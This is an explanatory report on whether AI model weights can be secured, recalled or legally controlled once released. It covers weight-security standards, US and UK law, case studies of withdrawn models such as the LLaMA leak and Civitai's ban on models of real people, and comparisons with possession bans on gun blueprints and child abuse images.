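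A company can use cryptography to prove some related things. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a method for proving that a model has undergone "unlearning", the removal of what it learned from particular data. The company first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that ties the company to one set of weights without revealing them. After changing the model, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, showing that it made the change correctly but disclosing nothing else about the weights. Every later prediction must come with a reference to the new fingerprint, so a customer can be confident that the answers come from the changed model.

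The old weights may still be on a disk, however. *ZK-APEX* guarantees "verifiable use" but leaves the physical deletion of earlier weights out of scope, noting that secure deletion is a hard problem in its own right and often requires trusted hardware. A proof about one file can show what that file is and what somebody did with it, but not that no other copy exists, because the proof would be the same either way.

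Trusted hardware could avoid part of the problem by making copies unusable rather than deleting them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list models that can run only on specific hardware among the ways to limit proliferation. If every copy depended on a key held in a few devices, destroying those devices would disable every copy. A recall would then not require finding each copy, and inspectors could count the devices. But anyone who obtained a single unlocked copy could still spread it. Barnett and colleagues also rate the technology's readiness as low, their term for ideas without a working prototype.

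### What custody requires

Because recall is so unreliable, much depends on keeping the weights from getting out. RAND's 2024 report describes what this would take, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND focused on weights because a thief who had them would need only the model's architecture and computing power for inference, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

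Weights are also easier to guard than most of a developer's other secrets. The file is very large, so an unauthorised transfer is easier to notice. If a developer limited unexplained outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about three months to leave. Most employees can also work through an interface that never gives them the whole file. But an engineer can remember a model's architecture, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass on some of the methods behind a model. Guarding weights well therefore does not prevent a rival from learning how to train its own.

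The 2024 report ranks protection on a scale of five security levels. It identifies 38 distinct routes of attack and considers attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 5, the highest, could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the most capable states, but this can't be confirmed because nobody can test a defence against every secret technique that such a state may have.

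*Closing the AI Security Gap* judged in 2026 that leading companies' security was broadly equivalent to level 3, which would leave them exposed to states. An older forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most laboratories at level 2 or 3 and suggested that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. Both are outsiders' estimates, and companies understandably do not publish the details needed to confirm them. The estimates suggest that companies have made some progress in securing weights against criminals but not much against governments.

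The companies' own plans vary in ambition. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that commitments on weight security were a common component of twelve companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A commentary, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reported that Anthropic planned a standard to protect against theft by states once its models could dramatically speed up AI progress, while Google DeepMind's planning stopped at level 4. Its author doubted that either company was on track, mainly because neither had published a plan detailed enough to believe.

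Commercial use makes the highest level harder to reach. The weights would be safer on machines with no network connection, but customers expect the model to answer at any hour, so the machines have to be at least indirectly connected to the outside world. Some protections also take years to build. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls and aims for security against states by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because developers have to plan those long in advance.

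*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 experts and officials, concluded that AI laboratories face threats from states that no single company can address. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important priority. Hardware that protects weights while a model is running came fourth, and a tamper-proof module to store them came eighth. Several of the writers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from this advice. A year earlier, Barnett and colleagues, who sell no such services, had similarly judged that weight security still needed significant effort before it would work in practice.

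### What the law can do before publication

The law gives a developer fairly strong remedies while its weights are still secret. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, makes the break-in itself a crime, regardless of who owns the file. Henderson and Lemley (2024) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that the Supreme Court narrowed this law in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. It now covers people who enter a system, or part of one, that is closed to them, but no longer covers people who only break the rules for using something they may lawfully access. Someone who downloads published weights and removes the safety filter therefore probably doesn't commit an offence under this law.

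Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, which can include unpublished weights. A developer can sue the thief and any buyer who knew the weights were stolen. In extraordinary circumstances, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets a US judge order the seizure of property without first notifying its holder, to stop a secret from spreading. This is about the closest private law comes to a recall, and it could work against a few known holders in the United States. It loses most of its value once the weights are public because, although the thief is still liable, a stranger who downloads the file from an open website has not taken a secret. Henderson and Lemley add that a trade-secret claim over publicly shared content would depend on an enforceable contract requiring secrecy.

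Ordinary theft law fits less well, because it was developed for cases in which the owner no longer has the stolen object. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer who had uploaded the bank's trading code before leaving for another job. The court held that the code was not a physical good under the stolen-property statute, and that the bank had not lost the use of it. Congress widened the trade-secret offence later that year, but the court's stolen-property reasoning would still apply to weights copied over a network, although taking the developer's hard drive would be theft of the drive.

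To make people delete published weights, a developer would need a right that binds even those who have no contract with it. Copyright is such a right, but Henderson and Lemley think that weights probably aren't covered by it. US law requires a human author, and the Copyright Office has refused to treat prompts to an image generator as authorship, comparing them to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Developers similarly choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are largely functional.

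Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, even though no human writes it directly, and a developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no such human original. They also doubt that weights can be protected as a compilation of the training data, because the United States has no separate database right and collecting whatever the internet offers involves little creativity. Copyright may well cover the software that runs a model, but users can switch to other software. These are predictions about unsettled law, and Henderson and Lemley wrote that no developer had yet gone to court to enforce its terms of use.

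Contracts protect a developer even less against strangers, because they bind only the people who agreed to them. Someone who accepts a licence on the developer's website and then passes on the weights may have breached it, but the recipient never agreed to it. Courts also disagree about whether a contract can forbid copying that copyright law permits. The lyrics website Genius accused Google of breaching its terms of service by copying transcriptions of songs to which Genius did not own the rights. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that copyright law overrode the claim. Other courts follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 decision that makes such contracts much easier to enforce.

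Even if nobody owns a copyright in model weights, a government could still ban possessing them. Henderson and Lemley prefer public statutes to private terms for restricting harmful uses of AI. But without copyright, developers, who have the most immediate reason to pursue stray copies, would have less power to do so. Meta relied on copyright, which may not cover weights, when it sent takedown notices over the leaked LLaMA weights.

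## What happened when released models were withdrawn

Companies have withdrawn several models after the public had begun to download them, and in each of the six cases below somebody kept a copy. A withdrawal could still keep a model from most of the people who might have tried it, because the surviving copies may be hard for an ordinary person to get.

| What was withdrawn | Time in public beforehand | Who acted | What remained |
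|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Over two weeks after the leak | GitHub, at Meta's request | Copies on BitTorrent |
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | A few hours | Microsoft | Re-uploads on the same sites |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024 | About two years | Runway | Copies elsewhere, with millions of downloads a month |
| Models of real people, May 2025 | Up to two and a half years | Civitai | Over 5,000 re-uploads |
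| VibeVoice-TTS, September 2025 | About ten days | Microsoft | A volunteer backup and some official files |
| Mage-Flow, July 2026 | About eight days | Microsoft | At least one re-upload |

### A leak and a takedown notice

Meta introduced its first LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. In early March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and within days anyone could easily get the model through BitTorrent. One user proposed adding the link to Meta's code page.

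On 20 March an agent for Meta sent a copyright complaint to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Meta (2023) said that one repository, or project folder, hosted LLaMA or helped people download it. Other users had copied that repository hundreds of times. The agent had looked at some of the copies and believed that all or most of them infringed too, so GitHub acted against the whole network of 403 repositories.

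The takedown took Meta little effort, since one letter covered 403 repositories and the company did not have to establish in court that copyright applies to weights. But GitHub controls only its own servers, and BitTorrent users had been sharing LLaMA for more than two weeks when Meta sent the letter. The takedown made the model harder to find on GitHub but did not remove the copies people already had. The number of would-be users who gave up is unknown. Meta probably did more to reduce interest in the leaked files by later offering better Llama models for anyone to download.

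### Three withdrawals by Microsoft

Microsoft reacted much faster to its own mistake. In April 2024 its researchers published WizardLM-2, a language model they ranked among the most powerful open ones, and deleted it a few hours later. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, citing The Information, reported that they had accidentally skipped the toxicity testing Microsoft requires before a release. Such tests check how readily a model produces abusive or offensive text. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, the two sites Microsoft had removed it from.

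Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain* reported that the model's other safeguards were in place, so many of the people who saved it probably just wanted a good free model. A company is unlikely to notice a mistake and act on it in less than a few hours, which is long enough to download even a terabyte of weights over a fast connection.

Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice-TTS was only partial and came after ten days of downloads. The model turns text into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025. By 4 September the company had taken down the code and the models, and volunteers made a backup that day, according to vibevoice-community (2025). The next day Microsoft restored the project page without the code and explained that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its purpose.

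Microsoft (2025) at first described the project as disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No change to the company's own page could have met that condition for copies already on other people's computers. A later version of the page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), says only that the company removed the code, and it still links to the weights of a smaller version of the speech model. The volunteers also offer the larger version, which Microsoft withdrew, and have since added their own code for fine-tuning.

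Before releasing its next speech model in December 2025, Microsoft built in a set of voices instead of letting users supply recordings, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people). It asked anyone who needed a different voice to contact the team.

Microsoft released Mage-Flow, an image generator, on 22 July 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), and the model disappeared from Hugging Face around 30 July. In *Mage-Flow*, M-vdBerg describes re-uploading a copy saved before the removal, with checksums that let others confirm that the files are unaltered. M-vdBerg doesn't say why Microsoft removed the model, and the reason may have had nothing to do with safety. The model has 4 billion parameters at two bytes each, so the weights take up about 8 gigabytes and can be downloaded in about a minute over a gigabit connection.

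Microsoft had released VibeVoice and Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy a work and pass it on. The people who re-uploaded these models therefore had a right to do so, and M-vdBerg's offer to take the copy down if a rights holder objects looks like a courtesy. Microsoft could stop distributing the models itself, but it had little legal basis for stopping anyone else. These two cases are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a developer tried hard to get its files back.

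### Civitai's ban on models of real people

The largest withdrawal involved tens of thousands of small models. In May 2025, Civitai, a website where users share image generators, banned models designed to depict real people. It cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Many users had been making sexual images of women without their consent. 404 Media expected the ban to hamper these users significantly, "at least temporarily".

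Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, had measured the scale of the problem shortly before. They used Civitai's programming interface to collect every model variant that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" by December 2024. They found 34,439 variants, which users had downloaded 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they relied on uploaders' labels and did not test what each variant can produce. They counted only public files and suspect that people share many more in private.

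Four-fifths of the variants used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a small additional file. The variants averaged 433 downloads each, but the top hundred accounted for 1.4 million, nearly a tenth of the total. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded these variants, about half had shared just one, while one user had shared 975.

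Civitai announced the ban before it deleted the files, which gave users time to save copies. They had begun to organise an archive earlier in May, when the site hinted at a change of policy, and hundreds joined a chat group to work on it. Some shared software that moved models in bulk. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that over 5,000 of the banned models had reappeared on Hugging Face. Its reporter identified them using a list of deleted models from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich, who had found that Civitai removed at least 50,000. That total is plausible, since Hawkins and colleagues had counted over 34,000 at the end of 2024, when users were adding almost 2,400 a month.

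So at most about a tenth of the deleted models had turned up on Hugging Face when 404 Media looked. The archivists were still working, and some models may have reappeared elsewhere. Nearly all of the 50,000 probably still exist on somebody's computer, because the d^n formula implies that a file with hundreds of downloads is very unlikely to disappear completely. The ban may therefore have taken most of the models out of public view while destroying almost none of them.

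Even the models that returned were harder to find. The archivists had uploaded them under generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name did not bring them up. Users had to know about a separate index and look up the model there. The generic names hid the files from casual users as well as moderators, and the archivists could not easily avoid this. If they advertised the index widely enough for newcomers to find it, moderators could use it too. The reporter had used the index in much this way to find the 5,000 models.

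Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it would remove the models. Its rules are open to interpretation. 404 Media found nothing in the content policy that explicitly forbids models of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues had pointed a few months earlier to a clause prohibiting content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. They thought all such models on the site probably broke that rule.

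People who could not find a deleted variant could make a new one. Hawkins and colleagues report that this takes a small set of pictures and a short time on a good home computer. Nobody could replace a leading language model with so few resources. In this respect, Civitai's ban was a harder test than the withdrawal of an expensive model would be, because people who had no copy could still recreate what the site had deleted.

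### How much harder it became to get a copy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not estimate how much removing a model from the main platforms hinders casual users. The best available download figures concern Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator made by the New York company Runway. The model was released in 2022, and Stanford researchers later found images of child sexual abuse in its training data. Runway removed it from Hugging Face in late August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that the company called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. Safety experts who had been asking platforms why they hosted the model wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) that they believed their questions had prompted the removal.

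In the month before the removal, users downloaded the model from Hugging Face over 6 million times, more than any other image generator there. A few months after the removal, Hawkins and colleagues still recorded over 3 million downloads a month. If the two counts are comparable, downloads roughly halved. The withdrawal may not have caused all of that fall, since Flux, a popular competitor, came out the same month as the withdrawal and probably drew some users away. Both counts include repeat downloads, so they overstate the number of people. People who wanted the model had little trouble getting it, because copies were still available elsewhere on the day the official one disappeared.

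A comparison between platforms gives stronger evidence that rules matter. Hawkins and colleagues also checked the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants by hand to decide which were meant for deepfakes. Hugging Face had the stricter written policy on consent, and deepfake models made up 4% of the variants they examined there, compared with 18% on Civitai. The gap was wider among Stable Diffusion variants, with 11 deepfake models on Hugging Face and 799 on Civitai.

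Part of this difference has other causes. Civitai specialises in images and lets users browse by tags such as "Celebrity", which attracts people who want deepfake models. The researchers also used different cut-offs for rarely downloaded files on the two sites and looked only at LoRA variants on Civitai. Deepfake models made up 14.5% of Flux variants on Hugging Face and 35% on Civitai. A written policy clearly had limited effect if such a large share of variants were for deepfakes, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face mostly waited for complaints.

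Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors much more actively. Hawkins and colleagues found no models that broke it. The company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse imagery and was removing about five to ten such models a month. The researchers concluded that takedowns can work if a platform looks for violations itself. Their evidence covers only what visitors to Civitai could find, and people may well have shared the blocked models somewhere less visible. Still, casual users are unlikely to find a model that is missing from the main websites.

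More recent reports suggest that platforms still enforce their rules unevenly. A European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when plainly asked (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Someone who wants fake images of a particular actress might struggle to find the model that Civitai deleted, but could apparently get much the same result from a general tool and a photograph.

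The same is true of models without safeguards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose uploaders had labelled them as uncensored or stripped of their refusals. In early October Hugging Face removed one that its maker had explicitly advertised for cyberattacks. It left up other models with similar advertising, including some by the same maker, and did not explain the difference. Removing one model among so many does little to hinder even a lazy user, who can choose another.

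Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the results to everyone. How much a takedown limits casual access depends largely on whether similar models remain available. If a model can do something that no other public model can, removing it from the main platforms could keep it from most casual users for some time. If a dozen others do the same job, the platforms would have to remove all of them to have the same effect.

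### What nobody has tried yet

These six cases are a small and probably biased sample. Journalists are more likely to write about a withdrawn model if it resurfaces. A company that deleted a model before anyone had copied it would have had no reason to publicise the mistake, so the share of withdrawals that succeed is unknown. There is also little data on casual users. A good measure would count the people who looked for a model and failed to find it, before and after its removal, but no platform is known to publish one. Hugging Face does not even track downloads for M-vdBerg's copy of Mage-Flow.

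None of these models could have caused a catastrophe, and nobody responded as if they could. Meta sent takedown notices, but Microsoft seems to have done little more than delete its own files. Hugging Face left the Civitai archive online at least until 404 Media reported on it. No government is known to have ordered a search for copies or asked other countries to help find them.

A model that could help kill thousands of people would provoke a stronger response. The large platforms would probably block re-uploads within hours, and many hobbyists would delete their copies out of conscience. The model would then be much harder for an ordinary person to get than WizardLM-2 was, but these measures would have less effect on the holders who most wanted to keep it.

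The people who saved these models also had little reason to fear the police. Some had a licence that allowed them to share the files, and most of the others risked losing an account at worst. The threat of prison might have persuaded many to delete their copies, but none of the six cases tested this.

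## Laws that ban holding digital files

Some governments imprison people for possessing certain files. In Britain a person can go to prison for keeping an image of child sexual abuse on a phone, and in New South Wales for keeping the blueprint of a gun. These files are even easier to copy than a large model's weights, so the laws are the best evidence that possession controls can still work when copying is easy. People often cite the American controls on encryption software in the same debate, but those controls never made possession a crime.

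### Encryption software

Until 1996 the US State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition. Anyone who exported it without a licence risked up to ten years in prison, and officials treated posting it on the internet as an export because foreigners could download it. Americans could still own and use any encryption they liked at home.

US export controls on encryption did little to stop the spread of programs that volunteers gave away. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Because the rules exempted printed books, supporters printed the source code of a later version and shipped the pages to Europe, where volunteers scanned them back into a working program.

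The rules had much more effect on companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser at the time, gave its American customers 128-bit encryption keys but shipped a version with 40-bit keys abroad. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of the 40-bit keys in eight days, using spare time on his colleagues' computers. Most people use whatever encryption their software comes with, so for several years the controls weakened the encryption of ordinary users abroad, even though anyone who wanted stronger encryption could get PGP.

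Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He challenged the controls in court in 1995, arguing that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. A district judge agreed, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that a licensing system without firm deadlines or proper court review was an unlawful restraint on publication.

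*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than people often suppose, because the appeals court withdrew the opinion a few months later so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before that hearing took place, and a judge dismissed what was left of the lawsuit in 2003. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. An American ban on possessing weights would probably face a similar challenge, but the argument would be harder to make, because nobody reads billions of learned numbers the way programmers read source code. Even the *Bernstein* majority emphasised that much software is not expressive.

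The American encryption controls banned exporting a file, so they don't show how well a ban on possessing one would work. A user in Paris who downloaded PGP did not risk prosecution in the United States. Banks and software companies also lobbied against the rules because strong encryption had so many honest uses.

### Gun blueprints

In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed published the files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that a 3D printer could make almost entirely from plastic. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then demanded that the group take the files down, arguing that posting them was an unlicensed arms export. The group complied, but the files were already on the Pirate Bay, a large file-sharing site, and have remained available online since.

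Defense Distributed sued the State Department in 2015 for the right to publish its gun files online, and in 2018 the department settled and agreed to let it publish them. Several states objected, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement the evening before publication was due to begin. Commerce Department rules now require Americans to get a licence before posting ready-to-print gun files on the open internet, though federal law still lets them keep the files. New Jersey went further in 2018 and made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not licensed manufacturers, but it did not ban possessing them.

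New South Wales police printed two Liberator pistols within weeks of the design's release, each from about $35 worth of plastic, and one burst when they fired it. In 2015 the state made it an offence for anyone except licensed gun makers to possess a digital blueprint for making a firearm on a 3D printer or an electronic milling machine, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. The definition of possession includes control of a file on somebody else's computer, so moving the blueprint to a cloud account does not avoid the offence.

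Police cannot search every hard drive in Sydney for a few megabytes of drawings, so enforcement depends on other leads, as it would for weights. One early defendant drew police attention by advertising a printed replica for sale online. There is no good measure of how many people the law deterred from downloading a blueprint. The law has not ended gun printing, since police in the state have continued to seize printed guns. Hobbyists abroad have also published much better designs than the Liberator.

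Canada's 2023 law is narrower. It sets a prison sentence of up to ten years for possessing or accessing such computer data for the purpose of making or trafficking a firearm. Prosecutors have to prove the purpose as well as the possession, which makes convictions harder but spares people who download the files out of curiosity. Physical controls support both laws, because someone has to print the gun and find ammunition before the blueprint can injure anyone, and police can seize the gun and the ammunition.

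### Images of child sexual abuse

The strictest possession bans on digital files cover images of child sexual abuse. Britain outlawed making and distributing them in 1978 and possessing them in 1988. English courts have since held that downloading an image counts as "making" it because the computer creates a new copy, so a downloader can face the more serious charge. The US Supreme Court upheld a ban on private possession in *Osborne v. Ohio* in 1990. The justices counted the hope that people would destroy the pictures they had among the state's legitimate reasons for the ban.

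Detection relies heavily on software that reduces each known image to a short code, called a hash, and compares the hashes of other files with a list of known ones. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so in 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which still recognises a picture after someone has resized or recompressed it. American law requires online services to report the abuse images they find but does not require them to look. Most of the largest services look anyway, and in 2023 the US clearing house for such reports received about 36 million.

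Britain has started to require some of this work. Under regulations now in force, certain platforms must register with the National Crime Agency and report the abuse material they detect, according to dig.watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. In November 2026 the government announced in DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) that platforms must also remove users as soon as they share such material. IBTimes UK's *Porn Sites Face Major Crackdown* (2026) reports that new rules from Ofcom, the communications regulator, require pornography sites to use hash matching.

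Police can also match files on seized or inspected devices. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) describes a scan that checks a phone against a database of millions of known files in about 15 seconds. Border officers tried it on 44 devices whose owners had agreed to an examination, and 70% of the devices yielded useful intelligence. The Home Office does not explain how officers chose these travellers, so the figure can't be applied to travellers in general. Under the 2026 Act, officers with reasonable suspicion can require a traveller to unlock a device, and refusing without reasonable cause is an offence that leads to seizure and a full forensic search.

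Decades of enforcement have not eliminated child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds these images and has them removed, confirmed 311,610 reports in 2025, up 7% on the year before, though such counts partly depend on how hard people look. The Home Office factsheet cites an estimate that up to 840,000 people in the UK have a sexual interest in children, and adds that the authorities have identified only a minority of them. Still, the ban has kept the material off the mainstream internet more successfully than any copyright owner has done with films, and it gives the police grounds to arrest people who may also be abusing children.

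Matching finds only known files, so the border scan misses any picture that no police force has seen. AI widens this gap because every generated image is new. According to the factsheet, the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies that it found only 13 the year before. Police can add each video to the database after finding it, but the model that produced it can make another within minutes. This gave the British government a reason to target the models themselves.

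### Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026

In February 2025 the British government announced that it would outlaw AI models "optimised" to create child sexual abuse imagery (IWF, 2025). British law already banned the images but not the models fine-tuned to make them. The IWF, which had campaigned for the change, had found dozens of models trained on real victims (*AI giving offenders 'DIY child sexual abuse' tool*, 2025). One anonymous web page linked to models of 128 named victims. Offenders typically fine-tune an ordinary image generator on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results.

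Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, is probably the closest thing any legislature has passed to a possession offence for model weights. It adds a new offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 for England and Wales, and sections 73 and 74 do much the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

A person commits the offence by making or adapting a "thing" to create abuse images or facilitate their creation, or by possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. "Thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which covers a file of weights and the small add-on file that low-rank adaptation produces. The images include realistic fakes and some drawings, so a model trained to produce abuse images only of imaginary children would also count.

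The prosecution does not have to prove that the holder ever ran the model. A judge can impose up to five years in prison, a fine or both, and magistrates can impose shorter terms. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months must also register with the police as a sex offender. The offence also covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies, and if a company commits it with the consent or connivance of a director, the director is guilty too.

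The law provides several defences, which the defendant has to prove. One protects people who received the model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Another protects anyone who neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. The rest cover people investigating or preventing crime, the intelligence services, and Ofcom and those who assist it. None of these clearly covers a safety researcher at a university or an AI company. According to the factsheet, ministers can therefore authorise suitable organisations to possess such models for testing. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government presented a related power to let organisations test models' safeguards as a way to limit the production of child abuse images.

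An internet company that merely carries users' data, or stores it briefly to speed up transmission, commits no offence under the section. Nor does a hosting service such as Hugging Face if it did not know that a user's upload was an illegal image generator and removes the file promptly once it knows. The section does not require hosts to search for such models, but a host that ignores a credible report risks a criminal conviction, a risk that none of the companies in the earlier withdrawals faced.

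None of this appears to be in force yet. Section 255 sets the Act's starting dates but leaves ministers to choose the one for section 72. The first large group of provisions took effect on 29 June 2026, as DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains, but the official text still marked section 72 as "prospective" in August. In November, Powell's *MOJ circular* summarised a Ministry of Justice circular on newly commenced offences, which covers four other sections but not section 72. There have therefore been no prosecutions from which to judge it.

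### The parallel offence for intimate images

The Act's ban on possession doesn't extend to tools for making fake intimate images of adults. Section 99, in force since 29 June 2026, bans only making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply them, with a maximum sentence of three years. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) says section 99 also covers possession, but the section contains no possession offence, and the government's summary of the Act lists only making, adapting and supplying.

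The most likely reason for the difference is that an intimate image of an adult can be lawful if the person agreed to it, whereas no child can consent to an abuse image. Someone who owns a tool for making intimate images of adults may therefore be innocent. Section 99 also has a defence for suppliers who took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from making images of people without their consent. Whether someone supplied something "for use as" a generator depends on what a reasonable person would conclude from all the circumstances, so a supplier can't avoid liability just by writing "for entertainment only" on the download page. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police ten pages of guidance on the offence.

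The European Union has also focused on supply. Since 2 December 2026, providers may place an AI system on the EU market only if it has adequate safeguards against producing abuse images or non-consensual intimate material, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

The British Act also lets courts order people convicted of certain intimate-image offences to delete the pictures, though this power was not in force in August either. An order covers only pictures that the offender possesses or controls, and the offender must delete them only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Platforms have a separate duty, already in force, to take down a reported intimate image within 48 hours, along with any others they identify as substantially the same. Parliament evidently did not expect either measure to reach every copy.

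### Why a ban can work while copies survive

A ban on abuse images can be worthwhile without destroying every copy. The victim is better off if 1,000 people have the picture than if 100,000 do, and every deletion helps a little. The same is roughly true of a model that produces such images, since fewer users will usually make fewer images. A police force that finds 5% of the copies has therefore done some good. The formula for a complete recall, which makes the odds look hopeless, is hardly relevant here.

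Banning possession of child abuse images barely affects honest people. Apart from police officers, moderators and a few researchers, nobody has a lawful reason to keep such an image, so a court can infer a good deal from possession. Legislators can set heavy sentences without worrying about the effect on hospitals or small businesses, and juries are willing to convict. When the government tried to control encryption, by contrast, it had to argue against its own banks.

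Those sentences probably deter more than the odds of capture alone would suggest. A person convicted of possessing abuse images can lose their job, family and friends, even if the sentence is short. Many collectors also keep seeking and trading new material, which repeatedly exposes them to detection. A person who downloads a model once does not run that continuing risk.

Cooperation from large services matters at least as much. Google, Meta and Microsoft would not want abuse images on their computers even if the law allowed them, and the images are illegal in most countries, so moving a collection to a foreign website offers limited safety. A service loses little by deleting too much, except when the law covers material that is harder to classify. The 2026 Act also made it a crime to possess some kinds of adult pornography, including depictions of strangulation (Ministry of Justice, *Crime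 and Policing Act 2026: Offences relating to pornography*, 2026). Cole (2026) reported in *UK Sex Workers Wake Up to Sites Purging Their Content* that when the ban began, websites removed material that creators had believed was lawful, without telling them why. Large services can make a ban effective, but they are likely to enforce it more broadly than the legislature intended.

### How a general-purpose model compares

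The words "made or adapted" are mainly what keep ordinary models outside section 72. The offence depends on what someone designed or altered a model to do, regardless of what else it could do. The factsheet accordingly says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose models others misuse. For example, Runway made Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate pictures of anything, so a person who holds the original file is probably not committing the offence, even though the training data contained abuse images and offenders can misuse the model. A version that someone has fine-tuned on abuse images is illegal to possess.

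Some models fall between these two because their makers have removed the refusals without advertising any particular use. A prosecutor might argue that removing a safeguard against abuse images facilitates making them. The defence would reply that the maker wanted fewer refusals of every kind, perhaps for writing crime fiction. A court would have to infer the purpose from the training data, the file's name and the way its maker promoted it. Offenders do not always need a specialised model. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) quotes an offender who was surprised at how uncensored one model was and expected even more from fine-tuned versions. If the developer released that model for general use, section 72 probably would not cover the original, even if it became popular with offenders.

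The same "made or adapted" test would exclude most of the models that people fear could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a leading open-weight model could help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen. Its developer made it to write software, answer questions and summarise documents, not to produce pathogens, so the test would not cover it. It is dangerous largely because of knowledge that also makes it useful to a biologist. The test would cover a version fine-tuned to help produce pathogens, and perhaps the model that Hugging Face removed in October 2026, whose maker had explicitly advertised it for cyberattacks. But anyone who had the original model could make such a version again.

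A legislature could instead ban any model capable of causing a given harm. This would cover the original file, but it would also apply to everyone who uses that file for something else. If 100,000 people held the model and ten of them were planning an attack, the law would criminalize 9,999 harmless people for each dangerous one. Courts would also need an accepted test of capability, and a model's result might change when a user connects it to better software or gives it more computing time. Unlike someone with an abuse image, who can see what it is, someone with a model may not know what it can do.

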